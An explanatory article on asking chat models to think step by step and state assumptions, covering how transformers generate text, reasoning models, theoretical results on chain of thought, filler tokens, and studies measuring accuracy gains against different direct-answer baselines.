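# Asking chat models to think step by step and state their assumptions

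## The request and the argument for it

Step-by-step prompting means asking a language model, in the same message as the question, to write out its reasoning before it answers. People use it with chat models like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mostly for questions that need some analysis, such as whether to open a second shop, why sales fell in March, or which of two study designs is sounder. They often add two more requests, so a typical wording would be "Think step by step. State any assumptions you are making, and consider the question from several angles before you give your answer."

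Users who make this request generally hope for a better answer and one they can check. Whether they get either depends on how a language model produces text and, increasingly, on which model they use.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. The lesson page *Autoregressive Generation* puts the loop in four words: predict, sample, append, repeat. In symbols, the probability of a text of $n$ tokens is

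$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where the vertical bar means "given". Each token depends on the tokens before it and on none that come after.

The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts to write, including the user's message, the conversation so far, and any standing instructions from the developer. Prompt and output form a single sequence, so a phrase like "think step by step" shifts the probabilities of what follows, as does every other part of the prompt. The model's own sentences also shift the probabilities of what comes after them. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) made "Let's think step by step" a stock phrase with their experiments in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They ran the model once to get the steps, then again on the question plus those steps, with an opening such as "Therefore, the answer is" for it to complete.

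A chain of thought is text in which a model works towards an answer before giving it. A direct answer is a reply with no written reasoning before the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a problem for young children. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have? When the prompt contained a solved example that gave only the result, the model answered 27. When the solved example also included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and that 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The intermediate result, 3, was already in the text when the model had to produce the final number.

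One hand-picked problem can't show how often this happens, but it does show the order of events. Wei and colleagues preferred the term "chain of thought" to "solution" or "explanation" partly because solutions and explanations typically come after the answer. The order matters because, given the loop described above, reasoning that a model writes after an answer cannot have influenced that answer.

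### Models that reason unasked

The technique dates from 2022. Wei and colleagues got their models to produce chains of thought by including worked examples in the prompt, eight for most of their arithmetic tests. A few months later, Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and used only the sentence "Let's think step by step." The request people type today comes directly from that sentence.

For about the next two years, a model mostly wrote out its reasoning only if the prompt called for it. Then, on 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described them as models trained for chain of thought, whose reasoning tokens the user could not see. They were early reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before replying, whether or not the user asks. *Understanding Reasoning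 in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) lists o1, QwQ, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 as examples.

DeepSeek-R1 is the best documented of these, because its Chinese developer published the weights, the training procedure and the model's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how its forerunner, R1-Zero, came to reason. A fixed instruction told the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate pairs of markers. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, then favoured outputs that had the right answer in the right format. Nobody had to write examples of reasoning for the model to copy. As training went on, the outputs grew longer and the model began to go back over its earlier text, often with a "wait" or an "alternatively". Marjanović and colleagues call these passages "thoughts"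 but say they do not assume that the passages resemble human thoughts. The same caution applies to the term "thinking text", which here means the chain of thought a reasoning model writes before its reply.

At the start of 2025, models reasoned step by step only when prompted, but by the time of the education company DeepLearning.AI's review of the year, *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, most new ones did so without prompting, according to the review. Reasoning is no longer optional on several leading models. OpenAI rejects developers' requests that set the reasoning effort of GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol to "none". Thinking cannot be switched off on Claude Fable 5.2, according to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. Google's Gemini models think by default and adjust the amount to the complexity of the request.

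Experiences vary more among people who use a chat app. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists five thinking levels, Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, and the choice of levels depends on the user's subscription. Users on the Free and Go plans get Instant by default and can select "Think" for harder questions. So two people who paste the same request into the same app may be using systems that do very different amounts of reasoning on their own.

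The wording of a message gives poor control over how much a model thinks before it replies. OpenAI warns that on the Plus and Pro plans, telling ChatGPT to "think harder" does not move it to a different thinking level. Asking for less thinking can also fail. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually worked on the previous Fable model but, at medium effort or above, did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking. A user who asks for steps may therefore be changing the reply much more than the thinking that precedes it.

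The reply is the text addressed to the user, including any listed steps or assumptions. It is separate from the thinking text, and an example in OpenAI's developer guide shows how much the two can differ. When the model is asked for the capital of France, the summary of its thinking includes a remark that the answer is well known, the idea of adding a hint of the city's history and art, and a decision to be brief. The reply is a single sentence naming Paris.

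Users seldom see the raw thinking text. OpenAI withholds it but offers optional summaries. Anthropic does the same, using a different model to write the summaries, and with its recent models it sends developers no thinking text unless they ask for the summary. Anthropic also warns that some models, including Fable 5.2, may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the reply.

Reasoning models complicate what "show me your steps" means. In 2022 the steps on the screen were the chain of thought, and the answer came straight after them. A reasoning model finishes its thinking text first, then writes the steps in the reply separately. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The thinking summary is a few terse lines of division that end at 21. The reply then starts over under a heading, names Euclid's algorithm,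 and explains the method to the reader. The two agree, and anyone can verify the arithmetic, but a judgement about whether to open a second shop can't be checked that way.

### Five premises

People rarely spell out why the request should be worth making. Put together from what researchers, developers and prompting guides have written in its favour, the argument has five premises:

1. Written steps improve the answer.
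2. Stated assumptions make the answer fit the user's case.
3. Several angles correct an answer that would otherwise be one-sided.
4. The text shows what produced the answer.
5. The reader uses the text to catch errors.

Premises 1 to 3 are about the quality of the answer, and premises 4 and 5 are about trust, meaning whether the reader has good reason to rely on the answer or reject it.

Wei and colleagues made the original case for written steps. They argued that a chain of thought lets a model break a problem into parts, so a problem with more parts gets more text and therefore more computation. Anthropic similarly argues that a model answering in a single pass has to be right the first time, without scratch work, checking or a chance to change approach partway through.

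Anthropic's point, though, is about thinking text, which the model writes without being asked. The user's request helps only if it improves the answer, and a reasoning model already produces a chain of thought without it. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide written for the o3 and o4-mini generation, concludes that asking such models to think step by step is unnecessary, since they reason internally, and can sometimes hinder them. The guide gives no measurements for this advice, and the models it covers are now well behind the frontier. It does show that a person can believe firmly in chains of thought and still doubt that anyone needs to ask for one.

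The argument for asking a model to state its assumptions is that most real questions leave things out. Someone who asks whether to open a second shop may not mention the lease, the savings or the partner who wants to retire, so the model has to assume something about each. If the reply says "I am assuming you can cover six months of losses", an owner who can't will see that the advice doesn't apply and can write back. This improves only the second answer, and only if the owner reads the assumption and corrects it. A stronger version of the argument holds that listing assumptions also improves the first answer, because the model then reasons from a more suitable picture of the case. The request can also cover the user's own assumptions. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS) offers students and staff a prompt to paste into any chatbot so that it will help them notice what their question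 takes for granted.

Alternatively, the model can ask the user a clarifying question. According to OpenAI's guide, its reasoning models will often do this before guessing at missing information.

One well-known cause of one-sided answers is the wording of the question. Scribbr's *How to Write Good ChatGPT Prompts*, a guide for students, warns that a leading question gets the kind of answer it implies, such as when a prompt asks the model to explain why organic food is "clearly overrated". Asking for several angles is supposed to counteract the slant, whether it comes from the question or from the model's training.

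Some models reportedly do something similar without being asked. OpenAI says its models consider multiple approaches in their reasoning tokens. Marjanović and colleagues found that GPT-4o took one route through a simple mathematics problem and did not check the result, while DeepSeek-R1 tried several and kept verifying. But trying several approaches may not be the same as considering several angles. Two methods of solving an equation should give the same number, and if they don't, at least one contains a mistake. A farmer and a shopper can have different views of organic food without either being mistaken, and someone still has to decide how much weight each view deserves.

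Wei and colleagues were cautiously hopeful that a chain of thought could be trusted. They called it an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour that suggests how the model might have arrived at its answer, but added that fully characterising the computations behind an answer remained an open question. Google now tells developers, without the "might", that when a response disappoints they can look at the thought summary to see how Gemini broke down the task and arrived at its conclusion. This is the strong form of premise 4, and it is a demanding claim to make about a summary. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which written reasoning matches the process that produced the answer.

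The last premise is that readers can catch the model's errors. Wei and colleagues expected chains of thought to give people a chance to find where the reasoning went wrong, and Google tells developers to use what they find to steer the model towards the right result. For this to work, the error has to be visible in the text, and the reader has to read that far, recognise the error, and not drop the objection because the rest is fluent.

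A reader can catch errors in the written steps even if those steps did not produce the answer. Suppose a reply multiplies 12 by 15 and gets 170. A reader who knows the product is 180 can reject the result whether or not that line played any part in producing it, just as one can find the hole in a proof without knowing how its author came up with it. But the reader does need a true account of what produced the answer to catch causes that the steps leave out. If the owner's tired tone made the model more likely to recommend closing the shop, and the reply discusses only rent, checking the rent will not reveal that influence.

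The quality premises can therefore hold without the trust premises, and vice versa. Writing out steps might make a model right more often while omitting what led it to a particular answer, so the user gets better answers but a misleading account of them. Or the steps might match the model's reasoning exactly, mistakes included, and lead to an answer no better than the one it would have given directly, in which case the user gains only the chance to notice the mistakes.

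The two groups also need different experiments. To test quality, researchers can put the same questions to a model with and without the request and score the answers against known results. Even a large difference in scores would not show whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. To test that, researchers have to intervene, either by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it, or by altering the steps and checking whether the answer changes. To learn whether readers catch errors, they have to give readers texts whose errors are already known to the researchers.

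## How written steps can change an answer

Almost all of today's chat models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers. To produce a token, the model runs the text through the whole stack once, and each layer works on the output of the layer below. The number of layers is the same for every token, however hard the question is.

Within a layer, the model processes all the positions in the text in parallel, so a longer prompt gets more total computation, but the extra work is parallel too. An operation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer. A calculation made up of such operations is serial, and the number of layers limits how much serial calculation the model can do in one pass.

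Take 47 × 86. With written steps, a model can split 47 into 40 and 7:

$$40\times 86=3{,}440\qquad 7\times 86=602\qquad 3{,}440+602=4{,}042$$

When the model reaches the sum, it has already written both products and only has to add them. If it answers directly, it has to begin with the leading digit. The thousands digit of 3,440 is 3, but the answer's is 4 because the hundreds digits, 4 and 6, add up to 10 and carry over. So the model needs both products and most of the addition before it writes anything.

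A good model can do that, because neither product depends on the other and its layers can work on both at once. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave the open model Qwen3.5-397B ten solved examples and then asked it to answer four-digit multiplications with no written steps. It got 90.6% right, but it scored close to zero on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations. Nested operations have to be solved from the inside out, so the results roughly fit what we would expect if serial depth were the bottleneck, although the experiment did not isolate depth as the cause.

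### What the theorems prove

Theorists model a single pass as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, whose depth stays the same however long the input is. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a transformer can compute if it may write tokens before answering. The number of tokens it needs depends on the length of the input, $n$.

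| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve |
| About $\log n$ | Little or nothing more |
| About $n$ | Anything a finite-state machine can do |
| A polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. Without intermediate tokens, transformers can't simulate some of these machines on long inputs, and they can't always tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.

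The limits on transformers that answer directly rest on unproved conjectures in complexity theory that most specialists believe. They also assume that the model's numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. The positive results assume an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which one position reads from others) and a slight change to the standard architecture. They show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

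*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can work through any circuit of $T$ gates by writing $T$ tokens. Each token records the output of one gate. The next pass reads the earlier outputs, computes one more gate and writes down the result. Because written results enter the next pass at the first layer, the model can use all its layers to compute the next gate.

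Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine a sequence of reorderings of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing one of five, but even shallow models learned the task when they wrote out steps. To test whether the extra information in training explained the difference, they gave another group of models the same partial results as training targets. Those models could not write the results out and read them back, and they did not solve the task well.

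A trained model can depend on its written steps to get the right answer. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if filler replaces the chain of thought, no transformer can beat the best fixed-depth circuit for the task, however it was trained. The paper's main test amounts to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of rotations. Small transformers that wrote down every intermediate orientation were always right on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written chain with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, which is chance. Chains that skipped some of the intermediate orientations also did no better than chance.

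Trained models can fail on problems far shorter than the theoretical limit. Models trained to answer directly could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. Large models have many more layers (Qwen3-235B has 94), so the questions people usually type seem to fall well within the limit. But when Qwen3-32B was given the same puzzle in words, with lists of only four rotations, it got 62% right with its full chain of thought and at most 3% with filler or nothing in its place.

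### Computation, intermediate results or recall

The theorems concern long inputs, so they don't explain why steps helped so much in 2022 on word problems with only a few operations. There are at least three possible explanations: the extra tokens may give the model more computation regardless of what they contain, the text may hold intermediate results that the model can use, or writing about the topic may help it recall relevant knowledge.

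Wei and colleagues tried to separate these by changing the worked examples in the prompt. In one version, the model wrote only an equation before its answer. In another, it wrote one dot for each character in the equation. In a third, it answered first and reasoned afterwards. The table gives the percentage correct for LaMDA 137B, a Google model of the time. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems that take several steps, while many of those in MAWPS take one or two. In the coin task, a coin starts heads up, two people each either flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up.

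| What the model wrote | GSM8K | MAWPS | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 49.0 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 99.6 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 43.6 | 50.2 |

The dots did not help, so extra tokens alone were not enough for this model. Equations helped on the easier problems but not on GSM8K, and Wei and colleagues suspect that those questions were too hard to turn directly into an equation. In their example, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a table tennis session and 25% more in the next 20. The model wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, taking a quarter of the minutes instead of the points. It also got the arithmetic wrong, because the expression equals 9, which happens to be the right total. With full sentences, it found 5 points for the second period and 9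 overall.

Putting the reasoning after the answer was meant to test whether the worked examples helped only by prompting the model to recall relevant knowledge. If so, they should still have helped when the answer came first, but they barely did. However, this order also meant that the model's own written reasoning came too late to affect the answer. The result therefore can't rule out that writing down a relevant fact *before* answering helps, and arithmetic is a poor test of that effect.

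### Filler tokens in newer models

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) later showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that filler tokens, such as dots, can match a chain of thought on certain tasks. They also noted that commercial models of the day, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with them on common benchmarks.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler, either dots or counting sequences, between the question and the answer, with no written reasoning. On questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, it rose from 31% to 61%, and that of Kimi K2, another open model, rose from 18% to 36%. Adding two recalled facts improved much less, from 21% to 24% for DeepSeek V3. Filler placed before the question did not help.

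This is consistent with the theorems. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that filler gives a transformer more parallel workspace but no more serial steps, so it remains strictly weaker than one that writes a chain of thought. Brauer and colleagues saw something similar when they decoded DeepSeek V3's internal states. With dots, the intermediate values of an equation problem formed in the same order through the layers as in an ordinary single pass, but were spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

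Even the gains from filler may not come purely from computation. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler and found improvements of up to 13 percentage points, though filler never matched an ordinary chain of thought. The best kind varied with the model, the task and the number of worked examples. Lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score to nearly zero, apparently because the model dropped the short answer format and began writing at length. In one test on Qwen3-235B, filler helped even when the researchers stopped the filler positions from reading the question, so the model can't have been using those positions to process the question.

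Extra computation explains part of the benefit in newer models, and much of the rest depends on what the text contains. When He and colleagues replaced the finished thinking text of open reasoning models with filler and made the models answer immediately, accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks fell by 52 to 82 percentage points.

Written steps can help even a model that didn't write them. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave weaker models growing portions of a stronger model's chain of thought. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a weaker model that had to answer immediately usually succeeded only once the correct number had appeared in the text, which is just copying. But when the weaker models could continue the reasoning themselves, 88% of their first correct answers came before the number had appeared. They might have solved some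 of those problems unaided, but their accuracy generally rose as they saw more of the chain, so they were evidently building on the stronger model's unfinished reasoning.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that rely on specialist knowledge, what the weaker models already knew mattered more. Even when they had to answer immediately, 64% of their first correct answers came before the text revealed the answer, and their scores differed from the start.

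### Recall of stored facts

A model can hold a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it when asked. Written reasoning seems to help, even on simple questions that need no calculation. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes most of the benefit on such questions to better recall and little to breaking the question into parts. The reasoning seldom contains a derivation. More often it mentions facts related to the topic, which may make the right one easier to retrieve.

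*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) similarly finds that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have stored. It separates recall from two other explanations. Thinking might let a model try more candidate answers and so hit the right one more often by luck, or it might let the model infer the answer from related facts. For example, a model might connect Oasis to Manchester, Manchester to a club called the Boardwalk, and the club to early gigs by new bands, and so arrive at an answer it had never stored. Such inference should help whether or not the model has stored the target fact, whereas better recall can help only if it has.

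When a model recalls facts by writing them down, it may write a false one. The false fact enters the text in the same way as a true one, and the text that follows all depends on it.

### Planning and execution

Solving a problem usually involves deciding what to work out and then working it out. Suppose Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. The right plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. Someone who instead takes 20% off 48 may do the arithmetic correctly but will get 38.4, because the plan was wrong.

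Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, used a longer version of this problem to illustrate an experiment on the two stages. They had models write plans by turning mathematics problems into short Python programs and logic problems into formal statements. The answer then came in one of three ways: the model gave it straight from the plan, the model worked through the plan step by step, or software executed the plan.

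For many of the models and datasets, most of the improvement over a direct answer came from working through the plan in writing, and only a minor part came from having a plan. The software did even better in most cases, so Sprague and colleagues described chain of thought as a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a proper solver.

The computation argument explains this fairly well. In execution, each result feeds into the next, so a model gains most there from writing results down and reading them back. Planning depends more on understanding the question, and careful steps may not correct a misreading, however many there are. Planning was not always the easier stage, though. In 2022, LaMDA often failed to turn GSM8K problems into usable equations, and steps in plain language helped it do this. Sprague and colleagues tested stronger models, and a program with several named quantities is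 easier to write than a single equation.

### Questions with little to execute

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits a natural and widely agreed formal system, as arithmetic problems do. Chain of thought improved accuracy mainly on symbolic problems. Having several steps was not enough for a problem to benefit, since three simple inferences can involve almost nothing to keep track of.

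Many analytical questions depend, at least in their hardest parts, on facts the model doesn't have. One example is why a shop's sales fell in March. Some of the work is serial: dividing the total by the number of trading days, comparing the result with last March, and taking out the effect of a price change. Written steps should help with that, as would a spreadsheet. They may also help the model recall common causes of a dip, such as roadworks or a new competitor. But if the council closed the street for two weeks and the owner didn't mention it, the model can at best list a closure as one possibility, however long it reasons, because its weights contain nothing about that street.

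Deciding whether to open a second shop adds a different difficulty. A model can correctly project the cash flow in writing, but it then has to weigh a likely rise in income against a small chance of losing the first shop as well, and there is no agreed procedure for doing that. The theorems don't apply to this part because they assume that the question determines a correct answer. Written considerations may still affect the verdict, since every later token depends on them, but the computation argument gives no reason to expect a better verdict.

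A reasoning model has usually already done any work that must be done in sequence in its thinking text. Asking for step-by-step thinking therefore helps more when the model would otherwise answer immediately, and when the question requires calculation.

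## How much accuracy step-by-step prompting adds

Researchers usually measure the benefit of step-by-step prompting as an accuracy gain:

$$\text{accuracy gain}=\text{accuracy with steps}-\text{accuracy with a direct answer}$$

The gain is measured in percentage points, so a model that goes from 10% to 40% correct has gained 30 points, even though it now gets four times as many questions right. The gain depends as much on the model's accuracy without reasoning as on its accuracy with it, and it is surprisingly hard to get a chat model to answer without reasoning.

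### The first scores

Kojima and colleagues ran most of their 2022 tests on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised its accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K. PaLM, a much larger Google model, gained about 40 points on MultiArith and about 30 on GSM8K.

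The phrase did little for problems that needed only one operation. On one such set accuracy rose from 74.6% to 78.0%, and on another it fell from 72.2% to 69.6%. Accuracy also fell by about four points on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. On a question about where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model correctly chose "child's room" when it answered directly. When prompted to think step by step, it reasoned that a child's room is usually in a house, and chose "house".

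Kojima and colleagues did not put the phrase in the user's message, where people type it today. They put it at the start of the answer, and the model had to carry on from there. They also tried 15 other openings on MultiArith, including some that had nothing to do with reasoning:

| Opening of the answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
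| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| None (direct answer) | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |

Every opening that encouraged reasoning raised accuracy, by 28 to 61 percentage points. The others made little difference or lowered it. So the exact wording mattered a great deal on this model, although "First," did nearly as well as "Let's think step by step."

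The measured gain also depended on the wording of the prompt that did not ask for steps. Kojima and colleagues ended that prompt with a cue for the model to complete, and tried both a cue fitted to the type of answer and a plain "The answer is". On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that draw on several facts, direct answers were right 12.7% of the time with the fitted cue and 54.3% with the plain one. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the lower score probably means that many replies contained no usable yes or no. Accuracy with steps was 54.8% and 52.3% respectively, so the gain was either 42 points or minus 2.

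### Which questions gain

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences for comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers, and found 1,218 comparisons in 110 papers. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking where objects end up), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without.

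Sprague and colleagues do not count that last difference as a success. Writing out steps takes extra computation, and they argue that a fair comparison would allow the alternative the same amount, for instance by combining the answers to several differently worded prompts. Some of the exceptions also involved calculation or logic. A "spatial reasoning" task with a large gain mostly required counting steps in each direction, and a test of moral judgement had two questions in each item, so the model had to combine two verdicts.

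They then ran their own tests on 14 models and 20 datasets. The gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The wording of the request made only a slight difference, unlike in 2022. Thirteen of the datasets tested knowledge, common sense or informal reasoning. Step-by-step prompting gave a statistically significant improvement in 59 of the 182 pairings of a model with one of these datasets, after a strict correction for the number of tests. But 26 of the 59 were on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and both contain a good deal of mathematics.

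To see where the improvement on these exams came from, Sprague and colleagues sorted the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU. On the rest, direct answers were almost exactly as accurate as step-by-step ones. The test is crude but clever, because it needs no judgement about what counts as mathematics. It is less useful for deciding when to ask for steps, since the equals sign may appear only in the response. For questions without mathematics, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that predicted when steps would help.

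Nearly all of these datasets have short answers that a program can mark. BiGGen Bench is closer to what people ask chat models, because it calls for free-form responses. For this benchmark, Sprague and colleagues asked the models to plan each response before writing it. Another model then scored the response from 1 to 5 without seeing the plan. Planning only mildly raised the share of responses scoring 4 or better, even though the benchmark includes mathematics and other reasoning questions.

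That result is weak evidence against planning an answer about, say, a second shop. A model gave the score, so it doesn't measure how any advice turned out. The "direct" responses may also have contained plenty of reasoning, since a free-form response has room for it even without a plan.

### Direct answers that contain reasoning

The same problem affects questions with short answers. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them the model could still reason in its direct answer. They measured the effect of this by collecting direct answers in two ways.

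For the *requested baseline*, they asked the model to give only its final answer. For the *forced baseline*, they made the same request but also wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and allowed at most 16 more tokens, which is enough for a number but not for reasoning. They subtracted each baseline's accuracy from the same model's accuracy when told "Let's think step by step."

One of their examples asks what number to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. When a Qwen model was asked for only the answer, it still began to explain reciprocals and reached 3/2 after 84 tokens. When forced to answer immediately, it wrote 10 × 3/2, which is wrong because the question asks only for the multiplier. When asked for steps, it got 3/2 again but took 218 tokens.

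The main experiment used 29 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with up to 35 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (a selection from MATH) and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. Ariel and colleagues called a requested answer "long" if it ran past 16 tokens. On average, 43% of the answers were long on each of the two mathematics tests and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, some models almost never gave a long answer and at least one always did. Even with the blunter instruction "Do not show any working under any circumstances", the models gave long answers a third of the time.

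Long answers do not always contain reasoning. Ariel and colleagues used another model to check a sample of 2,525 answers for steps towards the answer, and its labels matched those of human raters about as closely as the raters' labels matched each other. By its labels, 63% of the long answers on GSM8K contained a step, as did 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. At most 1% of short answers contained a step.

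When asked for only an answer, models sometimes wrote out steps anyway, and those steps helped. On the MATH-500 questions where they did this, they were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% when forced to answer without steps and 46.9% when asked for steps. They were also more likely to do this on hard questions. Comparing prompts that ask for steps with prompts that ask for only an answer therefore understates how much the steps help.

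If long answers score like answers with steps and short ones like forced answers, a simple formula relates the two gains. With $w$ for the share of requested answers that are long,

$$\text{gain over requested}\approx(1-w)\times\text{gain over forced}$$

The formula fits the results for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, well. Ariel and colleagues ran it with its built-in reasoning switched off, and it was the most accurate of their models on both mathematics tests. On 398 questions from MATH-500, step-by-step prompting raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over its forced answers but only 2.7 over its requested ones. It had answered 79% of the questions at length when asked for the answer alone, so the formula predicts a gain over requested answers of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points.

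The next table gives its accuracy on a smaller set of 100 questions per benchmark. HotpotQA questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Their answers are often long names, so "long" means over 64 tokens for this benchmark.

| Benchmark | Forced (%) | Requested (%) | With steps (%) | Long requested answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.2 | 94.9 | 96.3 | 76 |
| MATH-500 | 83.9 | 95.5 | 98.9 | 76 |
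| BIG-Bench Hard | 75.9 | 84.0 | 92.0 | 39 |
| HotpotQA | 63.9 | 63.5 | 66.0 | 1 |

The choice of baseline also changes which models seem to benefit most. When the 29 models were compared in pairs, switching baselines reversed which model gained more in about one pair in five. On MATH-500, larger models gained more than smaller ones in seven of eight model series under the requested baseline, but in only four under the forced one. If a team had used forced-baseline gains to decide which third of the models should write out steps, and then run all of them with requested answers, it would have lost about 13 points per chosen model compared with a team that used requested-baseline gains.

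Solved examples can mislead in the same way. Showing the models five GSM8K questions with answers but no reasoning lowered their requested accuracy by 5.7 points but raised their forced accuracy by 2.9 points. The models copied the short answers in the examples, and the share of long answers fell from 44% to 4%.

The main finding of Sprague and colleagues holds with either baseline. On BIG-Bench Hard, symbolic tasks gained 14.5 points more than language tasks when the baseline was requested answers, and 18.2 points more when it was forced answers. The baseline mostly affects the size of the gain and the ranking of models, so a single published figure is not very informative about either.

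Forcing an answer also has problems. One Qwen model rarely wrote any working, yet on MATH-500 it got 36.2% right when asked for the answer and 50.7% when Ariel and colleagues wrote the start of its reply. Evidently the opening helped for some reason other than stopping the model from reasoning. The formula also failed on HotpotQA, where steps added less than a point for the typical model and length was a poor sign of reasoning. Neither baseline cleanly isolates the effect of written reasoning, though the forced one comes closer on mathematics.

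### What the phrase adds for a user

Both figures for Qwen4-Max are right because they measure different changes. The 16.0 points are roughly how much written reasoning improves the model's accuracy on these problems, compared with answering at once. The 2.7 points are the gain from asking for steps instead of the answer alone. A person typing into a chat window can't normally write the start of the model's reply or cut it off after 16 tokens, so the smaller figure is the relevant one when deciding whether to add the phrase.

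Even 2.7 is probably too high for an ordinary message, since most people don't tell the model to leave out its working. When Ariel and colleagues gave the 29 open-weight models no instruction about showing their working, nearly every answer on GSM8K was long. A user who asks only the question is likely to get some reasoning anyway, so the step-by-step phrase can add only what that reasoning lacks.

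*QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) may be an example of this. Adding a request for steps to the prompts of ten models without built-in reasoning mostly produced limited gains, even though 719 of the 769 university questions on quantum science require algebra or numerical calculation. GPT-4.1 improved most, at a considerably higher cost per question. The ordinary prompt contained only the question and the answer choices, which would have left the models free to show their working. Minami and colleagues attribute the small gains to the models' weakness at long scientific reasoning, which may well be part of the explanation.

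A small gain can still matter when accuracy is already high, because someone who relies on hundreds of answers would notice the difference. In the table above, asking for steps cut Qwen4-Max's error rate on MATH-500 from 4.5% to 1.1% and halved it on BIG-Bench Hard.

The phrase also matters much more for models that follow instructions to give only the answer. Mistral Large 3, another model in the tests by Ariel and colleagues, gave long answers to only 11% of the MATH-500 questions when asked for the answer alone. It got 49.5% right that way and 90.4% with steps. A user who writes "just give me the number" to such a model could lose about 40 percentage points of accuracy on questions that need calculation.

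### Asking a reasoning model for steps

All the figures so far come from models that lack built-in reasoning or had it switched off. On a reasoning model, the phrase can help only by adding to the reasoning the model does anyway.

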